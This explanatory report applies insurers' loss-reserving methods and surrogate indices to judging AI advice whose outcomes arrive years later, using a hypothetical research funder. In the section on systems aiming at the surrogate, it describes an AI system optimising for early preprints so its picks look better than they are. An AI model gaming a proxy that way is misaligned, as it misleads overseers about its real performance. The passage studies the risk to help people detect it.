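# Calibrating Trust in AI Judgments When the Truth Arrives Years Later

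## The problem of late answers, and how insurers estimate claims not yet paid

Trust in an adviser is well calibrated when people rely on its judgments about as much as its accuracy warrants. When an AI system fixes a bug, the user can often check the fix within minutes. Other judgments take years to check, such as advice to a funder on which research to support or to a ministry on which policy to adopt. This advice is useful only while the choice is open. By the time anyone knows whether it was good, the funder has spent the money, and the developer has probably replaced the system with a newer one that has no track record of its own.

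Non-life insurers, which cover cars, houses, workplace injuries and legal liability, face a similar delay. They collect the price of a policy before they know what it will cost them. A manufacturer, by contrast, knows the cost of a product before selling it, as Antonio, Beirlant and colleagues point out in *Chapter 14 Loss Reserving*, part of an open actuarial textbook. Insurers still have to estimate the cost of unsettled claims, and actuaries have developed formal methods for making these estimates, testing them early and deciding how much weight to give each one. No study appears to have applied the full set of methods to overseeing AI systems. Researchers have tried some of the steps on AI systems, and the case for using the rest is an argument by analogy.

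The problem has become more urgent because AI systems now do much of the work that involves slow-to-check judgments. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and runs none of it fully autonomously, according to a Reuters story, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, explains that "leads" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and puts the share in February below 1%. The 26% figure is itself based on AI judgments. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how the work on them had gone, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

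Most of what outsiders know about the quality of such work comes from tasks with quick answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which leaves open how far the result extends to more complex work. Anthropic (2025) also found that its engineers tend to delegate tasks whose results they can easily verify. Evidence therefore accumulates mainly for work that is easy to check, and there is very little for judgments such as which line of research to fund for the next three years.

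### Late truth, partial truth and no truth

Each year, a hypothetical foundation asks an AI system to pick 100 research projects it expects to succeed from a much larger pool of applications, and to give a probability of success for each. The foundation funds those 100. It defines success beforehand, counts the successes at the end of each year, and treats the count after three years as final.

The foundation will eventually learn how many of the 100 projects it funded succeeded. Until then, the early successes give it some evidence of the final count. Insurers' methods fit this situation.

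However long the foundation waits, it never sees how the rejected applications would have done with its money. A system that rejected the best project of the decade would therefore score no worse for it. The foundation could learn something only by choosing differently, for instance by funding a few of the rejected projects anyway. A ministry that adopts one policy for the whole country is in a harder position, because it cannot run the alternative at the same time. Insurers also have this problem, since they see claims only from the customers they accepted.

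Whichever option the foundation takes, no one can expect to learn the answers to some questions, such as whether its grants pushed a field in a better direction or whether a theoretical research programme was conceptually sound. Experts may disagree about such questions after ten years much as they did at the start, and a scoring rule can't be applied without a known outcome.

One recommendation can contain all of these. "Fund this laboratory and not that one, because its approach is deeper" includes a forecast that will come true or not (the laboratory will deliver), a comparison with an option not taken (the other would have delivered less) and a claim about depth that may never be settled. The methods that follow apply only to the forecast. The foundation has to judge separately how much of the recommendation's value depends on that forecast, and therefore how much reassurance the methods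 give about the whole recommendation.

### Reserves and the run-off triangle

An insurer's reserve is the money it sets aside for claims that have happened but that it has not yet fully paid. The reserve covers reported claims, such as a driver's injury that will need years of treatment, as well as claims the insurer doesn't know about yet, such as a December accident that will be reported in February. Actuaries call the final cost of one year's claims the ultimate. The reserve for that year is the ultimate minus what the insurer has already paid. The insurer knows what it has paid, so the difficulty lies in estimating the ultimate.

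They estimate it from the way earlier years filled up. All claims from accidents in the same year form a cohort, and the actuary lays the payments out in a run-off triangle, with a row for each cohort and a column for each age. The oldest cohort has a full row and the youngest a single cell. Here is a small triangle of cumulative payments, in millions:

| Cohort | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
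| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | | |

Insurers usually fill the empty corner with the chain-ladder method, which was well established by the early 1970s and which Antonio and colleagues describe as the most widely used reserving method. It starts from development factors, the ratios by which a cohort's cumulative total typically grows from one age to the next. The two cohorts that have reached age 2 had a combined total of 100 + 110 = 210 at age 1 and 150 + 165 = 315 at age 2, so the first factor is 315 / 210 = 1.5. Only year 1 has reached age 3, and its growth from 150 to 165 gives a second factor of 1.1.

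The actuary then multiplies each cohort's latest figure by its remaining factors. Year 1 is complete at 165. Year 2 comes to 165 × 1.1 = 181.5, and year 3 to 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198. Subtracting what the insurer has already paid leaves 0, 16.5 and 78, which add up to a reserve of 94.5.

Dividing 1 by the product of the remaining factors gives the developed share, the fraction of the ultimate normally visible by a given age. At age 2 it is 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. At age 1 it is 1 / (1.5 × 1.1), or about 61%.

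Real triangles have more columns but often a similar shape. Antonio and colleagues work through one for the accident years 2004 to 2013, with amounts in thousands. The first factor is 1.4925, the second is 1.0778, and the later ones fall towards 1 because few payments remain. For 2013, the youngest cohort, the insurer had paid 5,676. Multiplying by the first factor gives 8,471, and multiplying that by the second gives 9,130. All nine factors multiply to about 1.70, so payments in the accident year itself make up about 59% of the ultimate.

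The calculation assumes that later cohorts develop like earlier ones. If the claims department hires staff in year 3 and pays faster, the first cell might be 132 instead of 120 while the final cost stays at 198. The calculation then projects 217.8, and the insurer reserves 19.8 million more than it will pay out. If a backlog instead holds the cell down to 108, the estimate drops to 178.2 and the reserve is 19.8 million short. Reserving too little is more dangerous because the insurer's books look healthier while unpaid claims build up.

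A change in the last factor causes a larger error, because that factor applies to every open cohort. If growth from age 2 to age 3 turns out to be 1.2 for years 2 and 3, their ultimates are 198 and 216, and the insurer should have held 129 instead of 94.5, over a third more. The insurer had estimated that factor from a single cohort. An error like this, which affects many estimates at once and so does not average out as their number grows, is called shared error in the rest of this report.

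In 1993 the actuary Thomas Mack showed how to attach a standard error to a chain-ladder estimate. His formula separates the randomness of the claims themselves from the error in the estimated factors, and for the total reserve it adds a term for the error that cohorts share because they all use the same estimated factors. But the formula assumes that one fixed set of factors holds for every cohort, so the standard error leaves out the possibility that the factors themselves have shifted, which is where reserve models have tended to fail. Actuaries who distrust a young cohort's first figure because it is based on little data can use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which uses an estimate made in advance for the part of the cohort's claims that has yet to develop.

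### What wrong reserves have cost

Deficient loss reserves were the most common cause of financial impairment among US non-life insurers between 1969 and 2010, according to a study by AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurance. They accounted for about 40% of impairments, and rapid growth, the next most common cause, accounted for nearly 14%. These figures come from ProgramBusiness' *A.M. Best*, a trade-press account of the study.

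That 40% is a rough figure because AM Best's category combined deficient reserves with inadequate pricing, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) explains. The Academy's committee concluded that under-reserving by itself is not the leading cause of insolvency, because it tends to occur alongside poor management, underpricing and fast growth, and these are hard to separate. The figure is also out of date. AM Best's *Best's Special Report* (2026) counts 433 impairments from 2000 to 2024, but identifies a specific cause for only 115. Among those, catastrophe losses were the most common cause, with 39, followed by fraud or alleged fraud, with 25. Carrier Management (2026), an industry journal, still describes reserves as "a leading cause of insolvency", which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

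The Academy's paper reports that in 2002 US insurers had to add $23 billion to the losses they had estimated a year earlier, with 30 companies accounting for about $18.4 billion of it. At nine of those 30, the additions over the following years exceeded the company's 2001 surplus, which is roughly its own capital. If those nine had known the eventual cost of their claims and booked it in 2001, they would have been insolvent that year. Yet 80% of the 30 were still writing business in 2010 and were not in financial difficulty. Their claims fell due slowly, and the companies used the time to find capital, raise prices or leave bad lines of business. A long delay hides an error, but it can also leave time to repair it if someone notices before the claims fall due.

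Revisions of this size are still common. In February 2026, AM Best revised its estimate of the shortfall in the US industry's reserves at the end of 2024 to $9 billion, almost $10 billion less than it had first estimated.

### Scoring probabilities

A reserve is one sum for a whole cohort. The foundation's AI system also gives a probability for each project, and these probabilities need their own scoring method. People can apply it only at resolution, the moment when they learn a judgment's outcome.

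Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system gives each of 40 projects a 70% chance of success and 28 succeed, it is calibrated at that level. If only 16 succeed, it is overconfident at that level. A single project can't show whether the system is calibrated, because a 70% forecast allows for both success and failure.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose the system gives one project an 80% chance of success and it succeeds, and gives another 30% and it fails. The squared differences are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. An adviser who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.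 Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by inflating it to 90%.

Calibration alone is a weak reason to choose an adviser. Suppose 40 of 100 projects succeed. An adviser who gives every project a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but doesn't help a foundation tell the projects apart. A second adviser gives 70% to 40 projects, of which 28 succeed, and 20% to the other 60, of which 12 succeed. Both advisers are equally well calibrated, so a foundation that looked only at calibration could not distinguish them, but the second adviser's forecasts are much more useful to it and have a lower (better) Brier score of 0.18.

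Neither measure shortens the delay. Some successes appear in the first year, but a project without one by then may still succeed, so most of a cohort has no final score until the third year ends.

### Where AI advice differs from a book of claims

The foundation can build a similar triangle using counts of successful projects instead of payments. Dividing the insurer's figures by five gives plausible counts. The first cohort has 20 successes after one year, 30 after two and 33 after three; the second has 22 and then 33; the third has 24 so far. The factors are again 1.5 and 1.1, so the third cohort is projected to reach 39.6 successes, and about 19 more are expected across all the cohorts. The same arithmetic works for the foundation, but the conditions that make it trustworthy in insurance carry over much less well.

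One reason is that the foundation has so few cases. Suppose that 40 projects in a cohort will eventually succeed, and that each has a 61% chance, independently of the others, of showing its success within a year. The first-year count will then be about 24, give or take 3. Multiplying by 1.65 to estimate the eventual total also multiplies the error, giving 40, give or take 5, or an error of around 13% from chance alone. An insurer with 40,000 claims and the same pattern of delay would be off by about 0.4%. The foundation's error is probably larger than this calculation suggests, because its projects may not be independent. If the AI system overrates one fashionable technique, all the picks that depend on it are likely to disappoint together.

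The cases are also less alike than insurance claims. Claims for car damage settle faster than claims for complicated bodily injuries, so insurers keep a separate triangle for each line of business, which gives each one a reasonably steady pattern. A foundation's 100 projects might include a software tool that works or fails within months and a field trial that needs the full three years. If the mix shifts towards field trials, the first-year count falls even though the picks are no worse, and the chain-ladder method wrongly forecasts a bad cohort. Splitting the list into five fields would deal with the mix, but would leave only 20 projects in each triangle.

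The estimator also changes from one cohort to the next. An insurer's customers and claims practices drift, but most of this year's business usually resembles last year's. By contrast, an AI system's advice can change substantially within months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The foundation's three-year wait is about seven times as long as the five months between those measurements.

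The triangle's factors still hold if the new system finds more projects that succeed on the old timetable, because the first-year count rises in proportion. If the system instead favours, say, ambitious projects that succeed late, its first-year count would look poor and the factor of 1.65 would be too small. The foundation might then drop its best system because of a pattern in the results of systems it no longer uses.

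## Recording AI judgments and scoring them on early outcomes

The foundation can score a judgment three years later only if someone records it properly when it is made. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an attempt to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was rarely a simple baseline to compare them with. One, made in 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even precise forecasts could be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted people only from age 15.

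To avoid these problems, the foundation could write a log entry like this for every application before it decides:

| Field | Example entry, 15 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | If funded, the project will produce a main result that an outside laboratory reproduces |
| Probability | 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029 |
| Resolution rule | A public report from a team that shares no members with the project; if no one has tried, the claim counts as false |
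| Baseline | 35%, the success rate of similar past grants |
| System | Model and version, prompt, tools, limit on the number of steps |
| Information supplied | Saved copies of the application, the budget and two reviews |
| Human edits | Staff lowered the final probability from 45% to 40% after a call with the applicant |

The claim follows the form "Will event E occur by resolution time s?", which *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses to train AI forecasters. Changing only the deadline turns one claim into several checkpoints, so the foundation can score the 10% forecast at the end of 2027 without waiting for 2029. But the three checkpoints aren't independent tests, because a success in 2027 settles all of them.

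The log entry needs to include the settings the system ran with, such as its step limit, as well as the model's name. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to forecast developments in research. Claude Opus 4.5 got 16.7% of the questions right with up to 15 steps and 41.2% with up to 50. A log that recorded only the model's name would combine forecasts of very different accuracy.

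Saved copies of the documents let staff work out later whether the system misread the evidence or never had it. They also let the foundation put the same question to a newer system. The log should keep both the system's 45% and the staff's 40%, because scoring only the edited number can't show whether the edit helped.

A log still covers only part of the advice. Open Philanthropy says its staff state most of their grant forecasts imprecisely because the factors that matter most to a grant are often impossible or too expensive to pin down.

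### Turning a memo into claims

Most advice is written as an argument, so someone has to extract the forecasts from it. Suppose an AI system writes in a memo to a city council: "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Traffic will fall, shops will adapt, and the scheme will be fair." The council's staff could turn the traffic prediction into a specific claim and ask the system for its probability: if the charge starts by 1 March 2027, the city's counters will record at least 10% less weekday traffic entering the zone in 2029 than in 2026. "Shops will adapt" could become a claim about the share of empty shops in December 2029. For fairness, staff can ask the system to forecast what share of the charges the poorest fifth of households will pay, but the council still has to decide what share would be fair.

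AI systems can do some of this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent reads a news article and drafts up to seven rough questions, which a later step rewrites as dated yes-or-no questions with objective answers. The agent is instructed to write questions that have a findable source for the answer, that could plausibly go either way, and on which two good forecasters might differ by at least 20 percentage points.

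That last condition suits a contest between forecasters, but it could do harm in a log. If everyone agrees that traffic will fall, the question doesn't distinguish between forecasters, even though the whole recommendation depends on it. Staff would do better to score the claims that would change the recommendation if they turned out to be false. Otherwise a system could score well on details while getting the important things wrong.

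### Advice not followed

Each claim in the council's memo starts with "if". The council can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If the council never introduces the charge, it has to void the forecast, and the log will contain scores only for the advice that people took.

AI systems have also done significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, found this in a test around late 2025, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

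Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the question a decision-maker has in mind. Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer might be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues. That would not mean a Democratic victory harms the economy.

The foundation faces the same problem. Suppose the system gives a project a 45% chance of success if the foundation funds it and 20% if it doesn't. The foundation tends to fund projects that outside reviewers like, so funding is evidence that a project's reviews were good. Part of the 25-point gap would therefore exist even if the money made no difference. One remedy is to ask for many conditional forecasts, each holding the reviews, the team's record and other background facts fixed. Ten yes-or-no facts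 give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Alexander writes that at least one company tries something like this, but no one has studied how well it works.

Researchers have also tested conditional forecasts in simulated worlds, which they can replay. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game, and gave 24 AI models a report on each position. The models forecast later events, learned one true fact about what happened next, and forecast again. The researchers replayed each game 1,000 times to estimate the correct probabilities. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals.

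Lee and colleagues asked AI models how many people in a simulated epidemic would catch a disease if part of the population received a vaccine. This is a causal question because the researchers changed only the vaccine. All 23 models in that comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the results may understate what the models can do. The results suggest that a funder should take the direction of an AI system's conditional advice more seriously than the size of the effect it predicts.

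The foundation could measure the effects of its grants directly by randomising some close decisions. Suppose 80 of its 100 grants go to clear choices and 40 applications compete for the last 20. The foundation draws lots among the 40, then follows the funded and unfunded groups for three years. The groups differ only by chance before funding, so any difference in success beyond what chance would produce comes from the grants. The unfunded group also provides a fair sample for scoring the system's "if not funded" forecasts.

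One year's lottery would prove little. If 9 of the 20 funded projects succeed and 5 of the 20 unfunded ones do, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 15. Five years at the same success rates would give 100 projects in each group and reduce the standard error to about 7. Choosing by lottery sacrifices little if the system could hardly tell the 40 applications apart, but the result applies only to borderline projects. A ministry with a single national policy may at least be able to randomise the order in which districts start.

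### The foundation's triangle

Dated checkpoints also supply the cells of a run-off triangle. The earlier counts for the foundation followed the pace of the insurer's payments. Research often takes longer to show results, so these counts of cumulative successes per 100 projects are more realistic:

| Cohort | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 12 | 36 | |
| C | 8 | | |

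The chain-ladder method gives a first development factor of (30 + 36) / (10 + 12) = 3.0 and a second of 45 / 30 = 1.5. The projected totals are therefore 36 × 1.5 = 54 successes for cohort B and 8 × 3.0 × 1.5 = 36 for cohort C.

The projection for C is sensitive to small changes because only 1 / 4.5, or 22%, of the ultimate is normally visible at age 1. One more early success would raise the projection by 4.5, to 40.5. An outside laboratory could cause that change by publishing its report on 30 December instead of 2 January. If C's true ultimate is 36 and successes appear independently, the projection will vary by chance around 36, give or take about 11. The foundation can make it more stable by using a prior estimate, which a later section covers.

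The triangle can also be used to check the system's probabilities early. Suppose the system gave the projects in cohort C an average chance of 50%. We would then expect 50 successes in total, with about 11 in the first year, give or take 3. The actual first-year count of 8 is a little low, but it is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

In clinical research, an interim endpoint is an early result that partly settles a long-term question. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post about testing AI forecasters, gives the example of a model that predicts on 1 September 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If September alone brings 10,000, the forecast is almost certainly too low. The method works well for running totals. But only a small fraction of questions have a natural interim endpoint, and someone usually has to define each one by hand.

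### Surrogates and the surrogate index

Cohort C's projection is based on 8 successes. The other 92 projects have not succeeded yet, but some have made more progress than others. The foundation might track that progress with a surrogate, which is an early, measurable outcome used in place of a later one that matters, as tumour size is used in place of survival in cancer trials. Possible surrogates include preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and the number of outside groups that use a project's data.

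Online companies have long experience with this problem, because they test product changes for days or weeks but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, which serves the same purpose as a development factor. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts made an exception for rare, one-time events such as travel bookings, where other early signs can help. The foundation's first-year successes are also rare, one-time events.

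The surrogate index combines several early outcomes into one estimate of the final outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected final outcome given the early outcomes and the starting characteristics, or E[Y | S, X]. The foundation would begin with old projects whose final outcomes it knows. Suppose 70% of those with both a preprint and outside users after a year went on to succeed, compared with 40% of those with only a preprint and 15% of those with neither. With more early outcomes, the foundation would use a regression instead of these three groups.

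The foundation then applies the rates to new projects. If cohort C has 20 projects with both signs, 30 with only a preprint and 50 with neither, the index gives 14 + 12 + 7.5 = 33.5 expected successes. If one of the 50 had a preprint, the total would rise by 0.25, so small accidents affect this estimate much less than they affect the triangle's.

The foundation estimates the effect of a decision by comparing the average index in two groups. If the average is 40% for projects the lottery funded and 25% for those it didn't, the estimated effect of funding is 15 percentage points. The foundation has this estimate two years before the final outcomes arrive.

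The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing beyond the recorded starting characteristics influences both who gets a grant and how well they do. A lottery guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** once the early outcomes and starting characteristics are known, knowing who got a grant adds nothing to the forecast of success. If a grant helps a team keep a key researcher, and this pays off only in year three, the early signs miss part of the effect.
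- **Comparability:** early signs have the same relationship to final success in the old data as in the new. The chain-ladder method relies on a similar assumption.

Hidden influences can also break surrogacy. A team's fame, for example, may bring it both outside users and later success, regardless of the grant. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such influences makes the estimated effects too large. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with hidden influences. The foundation can't test the assumptions until some final outcomes arrive for the new projects, but it most needs to test them before then.

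Athey and colleagues tried the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, which assigned people in Riverside at random. Over nine years of follow-up, training raised the average quarterly employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes and used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to later employment. With six quarters of early data from Riverside, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the real effect faded.

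This is an impressive result, but the economists already knew the answer when they judged six quarters to be enough. The index gave only 4.2 points after three quarters, and someone in Riverside at the time could not have known how long to wait. The data also failed the economists' test of comparability at six quarters, although the measured discrepancy was only about one percentage point. The result depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption, without which the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

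Another field test suggests that how early results are combined can affect decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared targeting rules meant to raise revenue over 18 months. A rule based on a surrogate index detectably beat existing practice, but one based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not.

### How the index did in nine long trials

A wider test gave less encouraging results. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) used nine randomised trials of programmes in developing countries, such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The trials had measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. Bernard, Lee and Wang hid those outcomes, estimated the long-term effects with several versions of the index, and compared the estimates with the effects the trials had found.

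Every version of the index underestimated the effect on average. The typical shortfall was about 0.05 standard deviations, against an average true effect of 0.105, so the index captured roughly half the effect. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped. They also point out that the predictions varied far less than people's real outcomes. This is normal when the evidence is weak, and would not by itself distort the comparison if the early measures captured the whole effect, so the unmeasured pathways seem the more likely cause of the shortfall.

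The index was more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the full trials. That precision can mislead because the interval does not account for the possibility that an assumption fails. If an estimate is half the true size, a narrow interval around it may exclude the true value. The workshop experts gave the same warning about surrogates learned from non-experimental data.

In the nine trials, Bernard and colleagues also found no clear link between how well an index predicted outcomes and the error in the estimated effect. An index can predict outcomes well from things the programme never changes, so the foundation has little reason to trust its index's estimates of effect just because it predicted success well among old projects. Errors seemed smaller for simple programmes than for complex ones, but the evidence is weak because it covers only 16 programmes.

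The paper suggests treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a positive effect. That seems too generous for the foundation's case. The paper's training data came from the same trials, which made comparability easier to satisfy, whereas the foundation would apply patterns from old projects to picks by a new AI system. Hidden influences could also push the foundation's estimate upwards.

### Scoring AI judgments of research

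*Proof of Time* comes closest to the foundation's problem. Ye and colleagues froze the evidence at a cutoff date, usually January 2025, and asked 11 AI models about later events. They gave the models no internet access, to limit leakage, and scored the answers against what had happened by late 2025.

The questions fell into four groups. The first was about citations, either which of four new papers would get the most or how many each would get. The others were about which award tier a paper would reach, what a professor would work on next, and how well AI models would score on standard tests. When the models answering had up to 50 steps and a structured prompt, their overall accuracy ranged from 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 55.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

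Access to tools for searching the saved evidence raised average accuracy on questions about professors from near zero to about two-thirds. It added about 10 percentage points on citations and made little difference on awards. On the award questions, which come closest to a judgment of quality, the best model scored 33.6% on papers from after the cutoff. Random guessing among the four tiers would score 25%, and five of the 11 models scored lower.

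Some of those failures had little to do with judgment. Of the 1,759 runs the researchers examined, 29% ended because the model ran out of steps. An AI judge that read the successful runs noted luck or guessing in 43% of them. Newer systems have replaced all 11 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a foundation that saves its evidence could reuse the design with each new system.

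Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but citations and awards are imperfect signs of a good idea. They also reflect visibility and fashion, and may miss work whose influence grows slowly. The benchmark measures how well AI systems predict these signals within a year. Even if a system scored perfectly, the foundation would need separate evidence that the signals predict the success it cares about.

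### When a system aims at the surrogate

That second link can break when someone optimizes for the signal. Preprints predicted success among the old projects because promising work tended to produce them. Suppose the foundation now trains its AI system to choose projects that will have a preprint within a year. The system replaces 30 projects that would have had neither a preprint nor outside users with 30 from teams that publish quickly. The index gives each new project a 40% chance of success, up from 15% for each one it replaced, so the expected total rises from 33.5 to 41. If the new projects succeed no more often than the old ones would have, the true figure is still 33.5, and the foundation would wrongly conclude that its system had improved.

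Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks that don't lead to purchases. The workshop experts call this "metric gaming". One described a company that finds a link between users' activity at 7 days and at 60 days, and then sends a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

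Early results can even reverse. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Statisticians call a short-term gain that hides a long-term loss the surrogate paradox. The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare overall but more common in a few areas, including changes to signals of content quality. An AI system's judgments of research are also signals of quality, so the foundation has reason to worry more about reversals than the overall rate suggests.

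The foundation can create this problem even if it doesn't train an AI system. If it tries ten systems for a year and keeps the one whose picks produced the most preprints, it has selected for whatever produces preprints. Using several surrogates reduces the risk, because a team that rushes out a paper may still have no outside users. The foundation could also keep one surrogate out of all training and selection, and check whether it improves along with the others.

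The foundation still needs final outcomes. The workshop experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-term experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. They also warned that an index learned from one kind of experiment may mislead when applied to another. The foundation should therefore follow every cohort for the full three years, including those chosen by systems it has since replaced, and recheck the index each time it changes the system.

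## What back-tests of insurance reserves found

Unlike the foundation, insurers have records of many claims that settled long ago, so an actuary can pick an old year-end, estimate the reserve using only the data available then, and compare it with what the insurer went on to pay. A good back-test also checks the stated uncertainty. If a model gives unpaid claims a 10% chance of exceeding some amount, they should exceed it about 10% of the time.

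### A percentile for every insurer

Leong, Wang and Chen, in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap of the Paid Chain-Ladder Model*, ran this test on US insurers' annual statements from 1989 to 2009. They tested the bootstrap, which was the most popular method of its kind in a 2007 survey of UK actuaries. It puts a full range of outcomes around a chain-ladder estimate in five steps:

1. Calculate the development factors, and work backwards to the payment they imply for each past cell of the triangle.
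2. Measure the gap between each actual payment and the implied one, and divide it by the square root of the implied payment. If the implied payment is 100 and the actual one 110, the scaled gap is 10 / 10 = 1.
3. Build an alternative past by drawing one of these gaps at random for each cell. A gap of 1 drawn for a cell with an implied payment of 25 gives 25 + 1 × 5 = 30.
4. Calculate new factors from the alternative past, project the future payments, and add random variation to each one.
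5. Repeat 10,000 times.

Leong and colleagues used data only through December 2000 to project payments on home insurance claims from that year. One insurer, Company A, had already paid about $62 million on those claims, and the chain-ladder method projected roughly $30 million more. The company then paid $38 million over the next nine years, which fell at the 91st percentile of the simulated amounts. Leong and colleagues rescaled the dollar amounts to disguise the company.

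That could have been bad luck, since one result isn't enough to tell whether the estimate was too low or the range too narrow. Across many insurers, the percentiles should be spread evenly, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the scale. If too many fall at both ends, the ranges are too narrow, and if too many fall in the middle, they are too wide. If most fall at one end, the estimates are generally too high or too low.

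For claims from 2000, 46 of 75 insurers had results above the model's 90th percentile. An accurate model would have put seven or eight there, and if the insurers' results had been independent, chance would rarely have changed that number by more than about five. For claims from 1996, 45 of 76 insurers had results below the 10th percentile.

Leong and colleagues then pooled every year from 1989 to 2002, which gave 1,038 results for home insurance. About 20% were above the estimated 90th percentile and 30% were below the 10th, when each share should have been about 10%. The ranges were also too narrow for most of the other six types of insurance they studied. For private cars and medical liability, the estimates also tended to be too high.

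### Why insurers missed together

Actuaries distinguish independent risk, which is the randomness of individual claims, from systemic risk, which affects many claims at once. For example, unexpected inflation or a change in the law can raise the cost of every open claim. Systemic risk is therefore a source of shared error, and Leong and colleagues think the bootstrap fails because it omits most of this risk.

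They quote a 2008 report in which Australian actuaries warned that a model that fits past data well will "fit away most past systemic episodes of risk". This can happen in the bootstrap's third step, for example. Suppose a burst of inflation once raised nine payments together. The factors absorb part of the increase as if it were normal growth, and the rest becomes nine separate gaps. The simulation then draws gaps one at a time, so high and low ones tend to cancel out. If forecasts of nine equal payments are each off by 10%, their total is typically off by only 3.3% when the errors are independent, but by the full 10% when they are all in the same direction.

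Insurers also tend to err together in the same direction for several years. In this reserving cycle, most insurers set aside too much for a while and then too little. Across the seven types of insurance, claims from 1996 ended up costing a little over 90% of insurers' first estimate, while claims from 2000 cost 12% more than the first estimate. Most of the cycle comes from liability and workers' compensation insurance, where claims take longest to settle.

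### Correcting the ranges

Leong and colleagues propose two corrections. In the simpler one, the actuary takes each insurer and past year and divides what the reserve should have been by the model's average estimate. The actuary then multiplies each simulated reserve by a random draw from a distribution fitted to these ratios. For home insurance, the ratios averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 19%.

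Including systemic risk makes a large difference for big insurers. Suppose independent risk alone gives an insurer's reserve a standard deviation of 10%. Adding systemic risk with a standard deviation of 19% raises the total to √(0.10² + 0.19²), or about 21%. With 100 times as many similar claims, the independent part falls to 1%, but the total only falls to about 19%. The 19% figure probably overstates systemic risk somewhat, because each ratio also reflects the insurer's own luck.

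The other correction, the Wang transform, widens each insurer's range and then shifts it up or down by an amount chosen for that year. The range shifts by most of that amount if the insurer's past errors usually went in the same direction as the industry's, and by little or none of it if the insurer's errors were unrelated to the industry's.

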